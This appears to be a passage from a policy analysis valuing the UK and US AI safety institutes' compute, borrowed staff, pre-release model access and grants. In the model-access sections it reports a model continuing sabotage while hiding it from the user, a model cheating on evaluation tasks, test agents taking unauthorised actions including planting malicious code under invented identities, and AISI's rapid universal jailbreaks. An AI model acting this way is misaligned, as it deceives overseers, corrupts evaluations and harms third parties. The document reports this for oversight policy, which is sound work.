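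The government plans to address the shortage by spending over £1 billion to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). If AISI had 5 per cent of the AIRR in 2030, its share would equal the entire resource of 2025. However, the roadmap does not guarantee AISI a fixed percentage, and Narayan reported no change in the number of processors in either original machine between July 2025 and April 2026. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* now offers time on a further machine, Zenith.

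Part of the expansion will be rented cloud computing, which will make AISI's contribution easier to value because the government will have a bill for the hours used.

### The American route

The United States has more public supercomputing than Britain, and the Energy Department's national laboratories run the largest machines. CAISSI is in a different department, so it needs an agreement with a laboratory to use one. Any time it pays for is already in its budget, and it could not buy much. If CAISSI spent all of the extra $0.6 million requested for help from other federal bodies on computing at about $2.70 (£2) per GPU-hour, it would get about 220,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.5 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

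The closest American equivalent to the AIRR is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute computing, data and models, and researchers apply to use them. Safe and trustworthy AI was among the pilot's first priority topics. But the NAIRR mainly serves researchers and teachers outside government, so its safety projects add more to national research than to CAISI's own capacity. AISI's track on the AIRR differs because AISI chooses the projects.

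Countries can also share supercomputers. Britain belongs to EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, so its researchers can apply for time on some of the world's largest systems. A safety institute in a country without a suitable machine could get computing time this way, but it would compete with many other applicants and lack AISI's guaranteed access.

### Work that needs other machines

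Many of the models that matter most to a safety institute will never run on a public supercomputer, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and run the models on their own or rented hardware. An institute tests these models by sending them questions over a network, and the company may provide this access for free. The institute can still use a public supercomputer for related tasks, such as simulating the computer network that an agent tries to attack.

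Geodesic's project used time on Isambard-AI, but it also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training data and to have language models grade the results. So a surplus of computing hours doesn't fully make up for a shortage of company access, or vice versa.

Security classification also limits what AISI can run on Isambard. The British government sorts its information into three tiers, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* explains that only Official applies to Isambard, because it is a national research resource. Its operators have to meet the government's cybersecurity standards because AISI uses it, but hundreds of university projects share the system. If a test of whether a model can help design a weapon draws on secret material, AISI has to run it elsewhere, perhaps on computing that an intelligence agency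 has bought for its own use. A large allocation on Isambard-AI is therefore much more valuable for open research on alignment and control than for the national security testing that governments often give as their reason for having an institute.

### One machine in several totals

Anyone adding up public spending on AI risks counting these supercomputers more than once. Isambard-AI is part of the £250 million first stage of the AIRR and is funded through UKRI, which has its own budget total. The expansion appears in both the compute roadmap and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*, which presents it as progress on the national AI plan.

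The roadmap commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030, and DSIT received £2 billion for the AI action plan. These are separate totals, but they overlap. The OECD's database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026) traces the £1 billion expansion to the action plan, and the roadmap's total also includes it. Adding the two totals to get £4 billion would therefore count the expansion twice.

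The safety side of the comparison is just as easy to inflate. If AISI uses 5 per cent of Isambard-AI, that time is worth £19 million over four years at £2 an hour, and it raises AISI's share of the action plan's £2 billion from 12 to 13 per cent. The total should stay at £2 billion if it already covers the machine, because the hours have only moved from general AI spending to safety. Adding the full £1.5 billion to AISI's side instead would raise safety's share to 87 per cent.

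A government total can count the supercomputer time that AISI lends to a group like Geodesic under either AISI's computing or outside safety research, but not both. It should exclude the group's salaries, which philanthropists paid.

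## Staff lent by other agencies

A safety institute may need an expert for only a few weeks a year, and that expert often works for another agency. To test whether a model could help someone build a radiological weapon, for example, the institute needs a person with a security clearance who knows how such weapons work. Borrowing such an expert is usually quicker than hiring one. The form of the loan determines whether the salary appears in the institute's budget.

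### Who pays for a borrowed employee

An American employee on detail keeps a permanent job at the home agency but takes instructions from the borrowing agency. The home agency continues to pay the employee's salary. It bills the borrowing agency for that salary under a reimbursable detail, but not under a non-reimbursable one.

Staff lent without reimbursement do not appear in the borrowing agency's budget, and American law restricts such loans. Congress gives each agency money for specific purposes, so an agency that pays its staff to do another agency's work adds to that agency's funds without Congress's approval. For this reason, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, ruled in 1985 that unreimbursed loans are generally improper. He made exceptions for loans that also serve the lender's own purposes and for brief loans that barely affect its spending. The Energy Department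 could probably lend CAISI a nuclear scientist under the first exception, since stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its job. But that also makes it harder to show that the loan adds capacity, because the department might have paid for similar work anyway.

An agency can buy work from another agency at cost under the Economy Act of 1932 instead of borrowing a person. CAISI might pay a Department of Energy laboratory for test questions about nuclear materials. The laboratory would choose who wrote them, and CAISI's budget would include the full cost. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI. CAISI would then have money beyond its appropriation, but would have to spend it on the tests the buyers wanted.

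Agencies use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 to borrow people from outside the federal government. It covers staff of universities, state and local governments and some non-profit research bodies. Assignments normally last up to two years and can be extended to four. Most scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories are also eligible, because contractors run nearly all of these laboratories and employ the staff. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The visitor either takes a temporary federal appointment, and so joins the agency's headcount, or stays on the home employer's payroll.

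Intelligence agencies have their own rotation scheme, called joint duty. *Detail of individuals from intelligence community to Department of Commerce*, a U.S. Code provision that Congress passed in 2023, lets the Director of National Intelligence post civilian intelligence staff to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls. They keep their civil service status, but Congress did not specify who pays them. The provision covers only that bureau, so CAISI, which belongs to a different part of the department, would need some other legal authority to get staff in the same way.

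In British secondments, or loans, either side may bear the cost.

| Arrangement | Who bears the salary | In the institute's headcount? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reimbursable detail | Home agency | No |
| Reimbursable detail | Institute, by repaying the home agency | Usually not |
| IPA assignment | Either side, or both | Only with a federal appointment |
| Economy Act purchase | Buyer, as part of the price | No |
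| Joint duty posting | Depends on the agreement | Usually not |
| British loan, on the host's payroll | Host | Yes |
| British loan, off the host's payroll | Home body, unless it bills the host | Usually not |
| Seat on a joint task force | Home agency | No |

A reimbursable detail costs the institute money without raising its headcount. Dividing an institute's budget by its headcount can therefore overstate how well it pays its staff.

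### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISSI's main formal link with experts in other agencies is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group began in November 2024 with these outside members:

- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
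- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks and conventional military capabilities. NIST said each member would lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. It also said the members would work together to develop new evaluations and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

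CAISI gets much less from another agency's seat on a task force than from a loan of staff. If a biologist were on detail to CAISI, its managers would choose that person's work for the whole week. A biologist who represents the National Institutes of Health on TRAINS still answers to a manager there and fits the task force around other duties, so CAISI can ask for help but can't assign work.

The difference in hours can be large. Suppose 20 representatives each spend three hours a fortnight on the task force. That adds up to 1,560 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job. If each also spends two 40-hour weeks on a joint exercise, the total roughly doubles to 3,160 hours, still less than two full-time jobs. Twenty people on full-time loan would provide more than ten times as many hours.

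A few hours from the right person can still be very useful. If CAISSI wanted to know whether a new model could help someone enrich uranium, its engineers could ask the model thousands of questions but might not be able to tell whether a fluent answer was correct, or whether it went beyond the textbooks. A physicist from an Energy laboratory could write the questions, grade a sample of the answers and decide what level of help would be dangerous. CAISSI could then reuse the questions on later models. IFP expects that such tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so a few days of the physicist's time could improve dozens of evaluations.

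It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. In May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. It added that evaluators from across government "may participate" in evaluations and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. But NIST did not say how many evaluations they had joined, how many hours they had worked or what facilities they had supplied. An analyst can therefore list TRAINS as a source of expertise, but cannot estimate from this evidence how much staff time or money it contributes.

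Some evidence also suggests that TRAINS did not become the government's main way of coordinating in an emergency. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up another interagency task force when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. CISA had been in TRAINS from the start, yet it still had no access to the model weeks after the release. This doesn't prove that TRAINS failed, since its job is testing and not crisis management, but it suggests that a member agency cannot count on getting the models it needs.

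### British secondments

Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became AISI's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His official UK government biography, *Interim Director*, lists experience in running an AI research laboratory and in crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. He left after about 11 months. In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser, would replace him. Beaumont's return makes his time at AISI look like a secondment, though it is unclear which body paid him.

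It is also hard to say how much Beaumont's appointment added. Transformer expected it to strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that AISI had run several exercises and briefings with national security partners and across government to prepare for new AI capabilities. But he had joined only a few months earlier, so some of this work may have begun before he arrived. When AISI advertised for a director in 2026, the job included leading its engagement with the national security community, so that engagement should not depend on having someone from GCHQ in the post.

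AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their networks. Transformer names the centre as one of AISI's partners in government but does not mention any exchange of staff. The two bodies could cooperate closely without one. For example, the centre's specialists could comment on AISI's hacking tests without moving to AISI, which would give it useful knowledge but no extra full-time equivalent staff.

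The best British figures on lent staff cover the whole of AISI's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 186 people on loan to the core department on 31 March 2026.

| Staff on loan to DSIT | On its payroll | Off its payroll | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 6 | 53 | 59 |
| Longer-term | 122 | 5 | 127 |
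| Total | 128 | 58 | 186 |

Most staff lent to DSIT for short periods stayed off its payroll, while nearly all those lent for longer joined it. The 58 people off the payroll are the most likely to have cost DSIT nothing, though their home organisations may have billed it for some of them. DSIT's headcount of 3,895 covers only people on its payroll, so it excludes these 58.

Even a secondee whom DSIT paid for could be missing from AISI's budget line. When DSIT paid for short-term staff loans, it charged them to its administration budget, but its published plan for AISI covers only research and development budgets.

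DSIT did not publish how many of the 186 borrowed staff worked at AISI. Across the department, there was about one borrowed person for every 21 people on the payroll. At that rate, an institute with 100 technical staff would have about five borrowed people. AISI could have more because of its links with the security agencies, or fewer because its work is so specialised. Five people would not change the institute's size much, but they might include its only experts on a given weapon.

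DSIT had also lent 76 of its own staff to other organisations, none of whom remained on its payroll, so its net gain from loans in both directions was 110 people. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 while keeping her post at the institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Since September 2026 she has again held two roles, as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI gains influence this way but loses some of a senior researcher's time, which a count of incoming secondees would not show.

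AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, will make future figures hard to compare with these. A Cabinet Office official on loan to AISI before the move would now be working for their own department, so the number of loans would fall by one even if that person's work stayed the same.

Transformer reported in 2025 that Britain and the United States had also agreed to exchange staff between their institutes. A one-for-one swap would leave both institutes the same size, so its value would lie in what the visitors learned and taught. CAISI employs only US citizens, so a British visitor would probably have to remain an AISI employee.

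### What ten half-time specialists are worth

IFP estimates that a technical specialist at CAISSI costs about $350,000 a year. That consists of a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, equipment and other running costs, a ratio that IFP based on NIST's own budget. If other agencies lent CAISSI ten such people for half of their time, it would gain five full-time equivalents:

10 × 0.5 × $350,000 = $1.75 million a year

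The $1.75 million is 17.5 per cent of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation for 2026, and five people would add proportionally much more to CAISSI than to AISI. The lending agencies would give up somewhat less than $1.75 million. They would pay $976,000 in salaries, plus benefits, but CAISSI would probably have to supply the desks, computers and support staff from its own budget.

The $1.75 million is additional to CAISI's budget only if the other agencies lend the staff for free. If the same ten people only sat on TRAINS and gave it 5 per cent of their time, they would contribute half a full-time equivalent, worth $175,000 at IFP's rate.

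As with the analyst on loan from an intelligence agency, the specialists add to the government's total AI safety capacity only if they would otherwise have been doing other work. If they would have been inspecting chemical plants, the government gains AI safety work but loses inspections.

IFP calls free loans of staff from other agencies, IPA assignments and sales of evaluations "piecemeal", and says they are not enough for even a limited version of CAISI, which it thinks would cost $26 million a year. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, including its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Other agencies would have to lend it about 31 full-time specialists for free to make up the $11 million difference, and it would still be short of computing and contracts.

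### Where borrowing works and where it fails

The strongest reason to borrow staff is that some kinds of expertise exist almost entirely inside government. People who have designed nuclear weapons or studied nerve agents in secret laboratories work for a handful of employers and already hold clearances that a new recruit might need months to get. An institute that tests models for several kinds of weapon may also need each expert only occasionally, so a permanent post for each would waste money and talent. In its staffing estimate, IFP expects CAISSI to develop tests on chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons with the energy and homeland security departments, which would reduce the number of people CAISSI has to employ itself.

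AI researchers are much harder to borrow, because few of them work for other agencies. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the British civil service, for permission to hire some people without the usual open competition. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says AISI argued partly that the AI skills it needed "could not be found across government". The people it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. The commission agreed to approve small groups of appointments under set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews, and later expanded the scheme. AISI therefore had to find its AI specialists mostly on the open market, because secondments from GCHQ could not have fully met the need.

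Loans are also unstable. The home agency can end a loan early, and even if it doesn't, borrowed staff take their knowledge with them when they leave. DSIT told Parliament that it had no central record of how long its loans were likely to last, so a manager planning a two-year research programme around borrowed staff would have to ask each lender separately.

Lent staff are most likely to be recalled in an emergency. If a new model proved very good at breaking into computer networks, AISI would want cyber specialists to test it, and the National Cyber Security Centre would want the same people to help protect hospitals and banks. Both bodies could have counted on them in their plans. A written agreement about who gets priority would help, but it would not increase the number of specialists.

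Agencies that lend staff may also influence what an institute works on. Transformer wrote that Beaumont's appointment appeared to "cement" AISI's focus on national security. Ministers may have wanted that focus, and there is no sign that GCHQ gave AISI orders. Still, an institute that can easily borrow staff from security agencies, but not from bodies that study children's welfare or employment, will find it easier to test for cyber attacks than for other kinds of harm.

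Borrowed experts need permanent colleagues to turn their knowledge into working tests, and CAISSI does not seem to be recruiting any. In December 2025 it was inviting software engineers, AI researchers and biologists to register their interest in federal jobs, guest research posts and work with non-profits (NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*). By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, from cyber to partnerships, and none was hiring "at this time". The only opening it mentioned was a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, in which the Applied Systems team takes part.

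NIST gave no reason for the pause, which could be temporary. Other agencies could still lend the centre staff, but the permanent team those staff would work with may be shrinking. ABC News reported in November that people had been leaving.

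## Access to models before release

An institute needs permission to test a company's unreleased models, even if it has borrowed specialists and free supercomputer time. Companies grant this pre-deployment access for a few weeks under written agreements, and the terms determine which risks a tester can look for.

### What an access agreement supplies

In slides from March, NIST (2026) summarised CAISI's memoranda of understanding with AI developers. Under these agreements, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release and shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service. Without that waiver, a tester who tried to trick a model into planning a cyber attack would break the rules for ordinary customers, and the developer could close the account.

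Agreements can supply several levels of access:

| What the tester gets | What the tester can examine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use through an interface | What help a member of the public could get |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning | Sabotage, cheating and signs that the model suspects a test |
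| Details of the safeguards | Weak points that a patient attacker might eventually find |
| Technical documents and company staff time | How the company built and tested the model, and whether the test is set up correctly |

With ordinary access, testers learn little from a refusal, because a model may be able to write a working attack and still decline. They therefore ask for a version that refuses less often. OpenAI describes an example in the system card for GPT-5.5, a technical report published with the model that covers its abilities, tests and safeguards. CAISSI's specialists questioned the launch version about cyber attacks, and used a version with reduced refusals when the launch version would not answer.

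Written reasoning is the text that many models produce before they give an answer. It matters most in tests for deception. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, in simulated safety research projects where sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of runs. In 76 per cent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. A tester who saw only what the user saw would have had to infer the sabotage from the model's actions. AISI had the full reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for the two older models it used as a comparison.

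Access to a model's safeguards helps testers find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting the model to ignore those safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. When AISI looked for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave it the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the separate model that checks for forbidden content, and live feedback on which messages the filters had flagged. AISI often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. An outside attacker would not have had this information and would probably have needed longer, so AISI's speed is better evidence that weaknesses existed than of how soon criminals would have found them.

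A test can fail without documents and staff time from the developer. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that the scores did not reliably measure its ability. METR then relied on other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. But AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked, because OpenAI had misconfigured the version it supplied.

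The length of the testing window also matters for that check, because testers need time to find a flaw, wait for the company to fix it and then try again. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June and published the system card on 9 July, which left them about five weeks. That is enough for several rounds of jailbreaking, but it would be very tight for a study of whether a model helps novices do better in a laboratory, since researchers have to recruit people and watch them work.

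### The American and British records

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

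NIST described some of the terms but did not release the agreements. It said that developers "frequently" provide the centre with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings and were written to be flexible enough to keep up with fast changes in AI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements, according to Transformer.

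By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some on unreleased advanced models. NIST plans to publish only four reports in 2027 on its existing budget, which suggests that few evaluations lead to a public report.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, after about two years of work. Beaumont lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data, and wider British government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that each include commitments to work with AISI. Some of this work went well beyond testing before release. For example, AISI and Anthropic studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can introduce a hidden fault in a model.

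These counts do not show that the American centre does more testing, because NIST counted evaluations and AISI counted models. An institute that tests one model before release, again afterwards and once more with its safeguards removed could count three evaluations. Either count might also give an afternoon of automated questions the same weight as a month of expert attacks. Neither body has published how many of its tests took place before release, or how many people worked on each.

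### What the companies' system cards credit

System cards offer a rough check on these totals, because they often name outside testers and describe what those testers found. In July 2026, Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and reported that both listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISSI.

The GPT-5.6 card has no section on CAISSI's work but four on AISI's, which cover cyber attacks, sabotage, how easily people can monitor the model, and jailbreaks. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, and some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol reached the end in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

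OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, published in April, credits CAISSI, which tested the model's abilities in cyber attacks and biology before launch. CAISSI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on hacking exercises and on finding vulnerabilities. Its specialists also tested the model by hand and saw a marginal improvement over an earlier coding model. AISI measured the model's abilities too, but it also broke the safeguards, which took six hours.

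CAISI's credit disappeared between April and July. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. However, NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the ban either began late in the month or had exceptions. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as before. A halt to publicity would explain the missing section at least as well as a halt to testing.

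There are other reasons why a missing credit does not prove that nobody did the work. CAISSI's agreements provide for confidential results, and a company can fix a flaw without saying who reported it. A company also could not describe a classified test in a public document. Developers also choose to leave some testers unnamed. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that "a partner" saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, and rates the incident as low severity. That partner could be a government body or a private firm.

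The cards are still some evidence of government capacity. AISI appears in them repeatedly. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes AISI's tests of the model on simulated networks. The detail in the GPT-5.6 card also shows that AISI had deep access and people who knew how to use it. The public evidence on CAISSI shows only that it has tested many models and contributed to at least one launch in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how often its findings made a model safer.

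### Why access needs staff and computing

Access to models before release is part of safety capacity because an institute cannot do some tests without it, but the institute also needs staff to run those tests. If a thorough test takes three specialists four weeks, an institute with 12 suitable specialists can test four models in that time. If it also gets access to a fifth, it can test that model in the same four weeks only by dropping one of the others or testing all five less thoroughly.

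Model launches also tend to cluster. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An institute with access to all three would have needed enough staff to run overlapping tests, who might then have had little to do a few weeks later.

The amount of computing available also affects what an institute can find. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it allowed the model up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a narrow hacking task and up to 100 million per attempt on a simulated network. The model's results kept improving up to those limits. An institute that could use only a tenth as many tokens would probably have found the model less capable, even with the same access. The company may supply the tokens, but the institute has to provide the simulated networks, the monitoring and the people who read the results.

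An institute also has to keep the model contained, as AISI learned in 2026, and it has to spend more on safety as its access deepens. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes AISI cyber tests in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, with Mythos 5 accounting for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to win over its maintainer. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. The project rejected the code and investigators found no harm, but Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

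Deep access can also save staff time. If testers get a version of the model with reduced refusals, they don't have to jailbreak it before measuring what it knows. But extra staff cannot always make up for shallow access. For example, if a company hides a model's reasoning, testers using the public interface cannot read it, however many of them there are.

### What access is worth

Early access to unreleased models has no market price, because companies choose testers they trust and testers cannot resell their access. An auction would be dangerous, since criminals and hostile governments might bid the most for a model that is good at hacking and has no safeguards. Access is also worth far more to an institute with a skilled team than to one without. There are three indirect ways to estimate its value.

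The retail price of the model use is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an institute runs 100 hacking tasks with five attempts each, and tries two simulated networks ten times each. Suppose also that every attempt uses AISI's full token limit, and that 90 per cent of the tokens are input, the text that the model reads, which costs less than the text it writes. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Each attempt at a task would then cost $700 and each attempt on a network $1,400:

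500 × $700 + 20 × $1,400 = $378,000

That figure is close to the maximum for a test of this design. If the average attempt used a tenth of the limit, the bill would be $37,800, and companies often charge less for input that a model reads repeatedly. The company's own cost would be lower still, because the retail price normally includes a profit. More importantly, this method counts only the price of the tokens and leaves out everything that distinguishes the access from a customer's account.

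Staff time saved is a closer measure of what the safety institute gains. Suppose that reduced refusals and details of the safeguards save a team of five specialists four weeks each. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 a year per specialist, or about $6,700 a week, the saving is about $135,000. This estimate covers only tests that the team could have done more slowly without such access, so it leaves out those that no amount of work would make possible, such as reading hidden reasoning or testing a model weeks before release.

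A third approach is to ask what an independent evaluator would pay for access. A non-profit with $500,000 for a project that needs $400,000 for staff and equipment could offer at most $100,000. But many evaluators would expect the company to pay them, since they are doing it a service. The amount also depends on whether the evaluator may publish. A research group might pay nothing for results it had to keep secret, whereas a security agency might prefer secrecy.

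| Method | Value in these examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retail price of the model use | $37,800 to $378,000 | Ignores early timing and special versions |
| Staff time saved | About $135,000 | Cannot price tests that need access |
| An evaluator's bid | $100,000 at most, possibly below zero | Depends on the evaluator's funds and right to publish |

All of these sums are for one model, and the largest is less than 4 per cent of CAISSI's yearly appropriation. At retail prices, testing 20 models a year to the full token limit would come to $7.6 million, but few tests would use that many tokens. Staff time saved is the most useful of the three measures for comparing agreements, because it rises with the depth of access. None of the three measures what a government loses when it is refused access, as Britain was in September 2026.

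### Who can withdraw it

Early that month, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but this does not fully explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar US government restrictions. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

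Those fears looked well founded two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (covered in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, either American authorities had already reviewed GPT-5.6 when AISI tested it before its July release, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

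The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The episode lasted about five weeks. AISI's budget line and its claims on the national supercomputer did not change, but for part of that time it could not do its best-known work on some of the most important new models.

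AISI could still test a model after it went on sale, and such tests do find problems. But by then millions of people may be using the model, and the best time to change its safeguards has passed. AISI could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because it was not on general sale.

Most of the weaknesses of voluntary access appear in this record. A company can withhold a model, and a foreign government can persuade it to. The company also chooses which version to supply and when, and it can accidentally spoil a test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. An institute that depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. No public evidence shows that AISI or CAISI has softened a report for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

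Companies have their own reasons to let experts in, and the GPT-5.6 tests are good evidence of this. Before launch, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about $1 million of computing at an assumed $1.50 an hour. It also had the four private organisations attack the model for over a month, and fixed everything they found. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI was evidently getting help that its other methods had not provided, from a team that British taxpayers pay for. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

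This gives companies a reason to keep the arrangement going in ordinary times. That reason is weaker when a test could delay a profitable release, or when a finding would embarrass the company more than it helped its engineers. The public most needs outside testing in those same cases. A company's self-interest also offers no protection against a request from the White House.

### Making access less voluntary

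The newest American commitments do little to change this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says they cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

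The administration also has a framework for testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much access the government requests or whether CAISI can retest a model after a fix.

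A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further. As Transformer describes it, CAISSI would move out of NIST but stay within the Commerce Department, and it would license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. The bill's sponsors had not introduced the full text by July and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

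Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can face a fine. This power is aimed mainly at models on the European market, so it guarantees access more strongly after release than before.

In Britain, AISI's best results came from repeated rounds of work with company engineers, who explained their safeguards, repaired them and asked AISI to try again. A law can require a company to open an interface by a certain date, but it is much harder to require the company's staff to be helpful, and a company that resented the test could comply by giving the shallowest access the wording allowed. A law would therefore need to specify the levels of access it requires, starting with access to versions that have reduced safeguards and to the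 model's full reasoning, and set aside time for a second test after the company has made its repairs.

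## Universities, research bodies and other partners

Safety institutes get much of their knowledge about testing from outside researchers. A statistician at a university may work out how many trials a test needs, and a chemist at a company may write the test questions. An institute's budget already includes any grants it pays for this work, but it leaves out research that universities do with other public money and contributions from companies and charities. Press releases often combine all three in one total.

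### Counting a grant once

Suppose AISI spends £60 million in a year, including a £1 million grant to a university laboratory. The laboratory spends £3 million on AI safety that year, and the other £2 million comes from a research council and a charity.

| Source of the work | AISI's accounts | Laboratory's accounts | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's other spending | £59M | – | £59M |
| AISI's grant | £1M | £1M | £1M |
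| Research council | – | £1.5M | £1.5M |
| Charity | – | £0.5M | £0.5M |
| Total | £60M | £3M | £62M |

The two sets of accounts add up to £63 million because both include the grant, but the two bodies spent £62 million, of which the government paid £61.5 million. AISI's budget line leaves out only £2 million of the total.

### AISI's grants and their co-funders

AISI has announced sums for three grant programmes.

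| Programme | Launched | Sum announced | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | £8.5M, including £4M for the first phase | About £200,000 on average |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5M | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Over £27M, partly from other funders | £50,000 to £1M |

The Systemic Safety Grants pay for research on what could go wrong as banks, hospitals and energy grids adopt AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, AISI launched them with two parts of UKRI, the national research funder. Some of the money may therefore also appear in UKRI's accounts. AISI chose 20 projects in the first phase.

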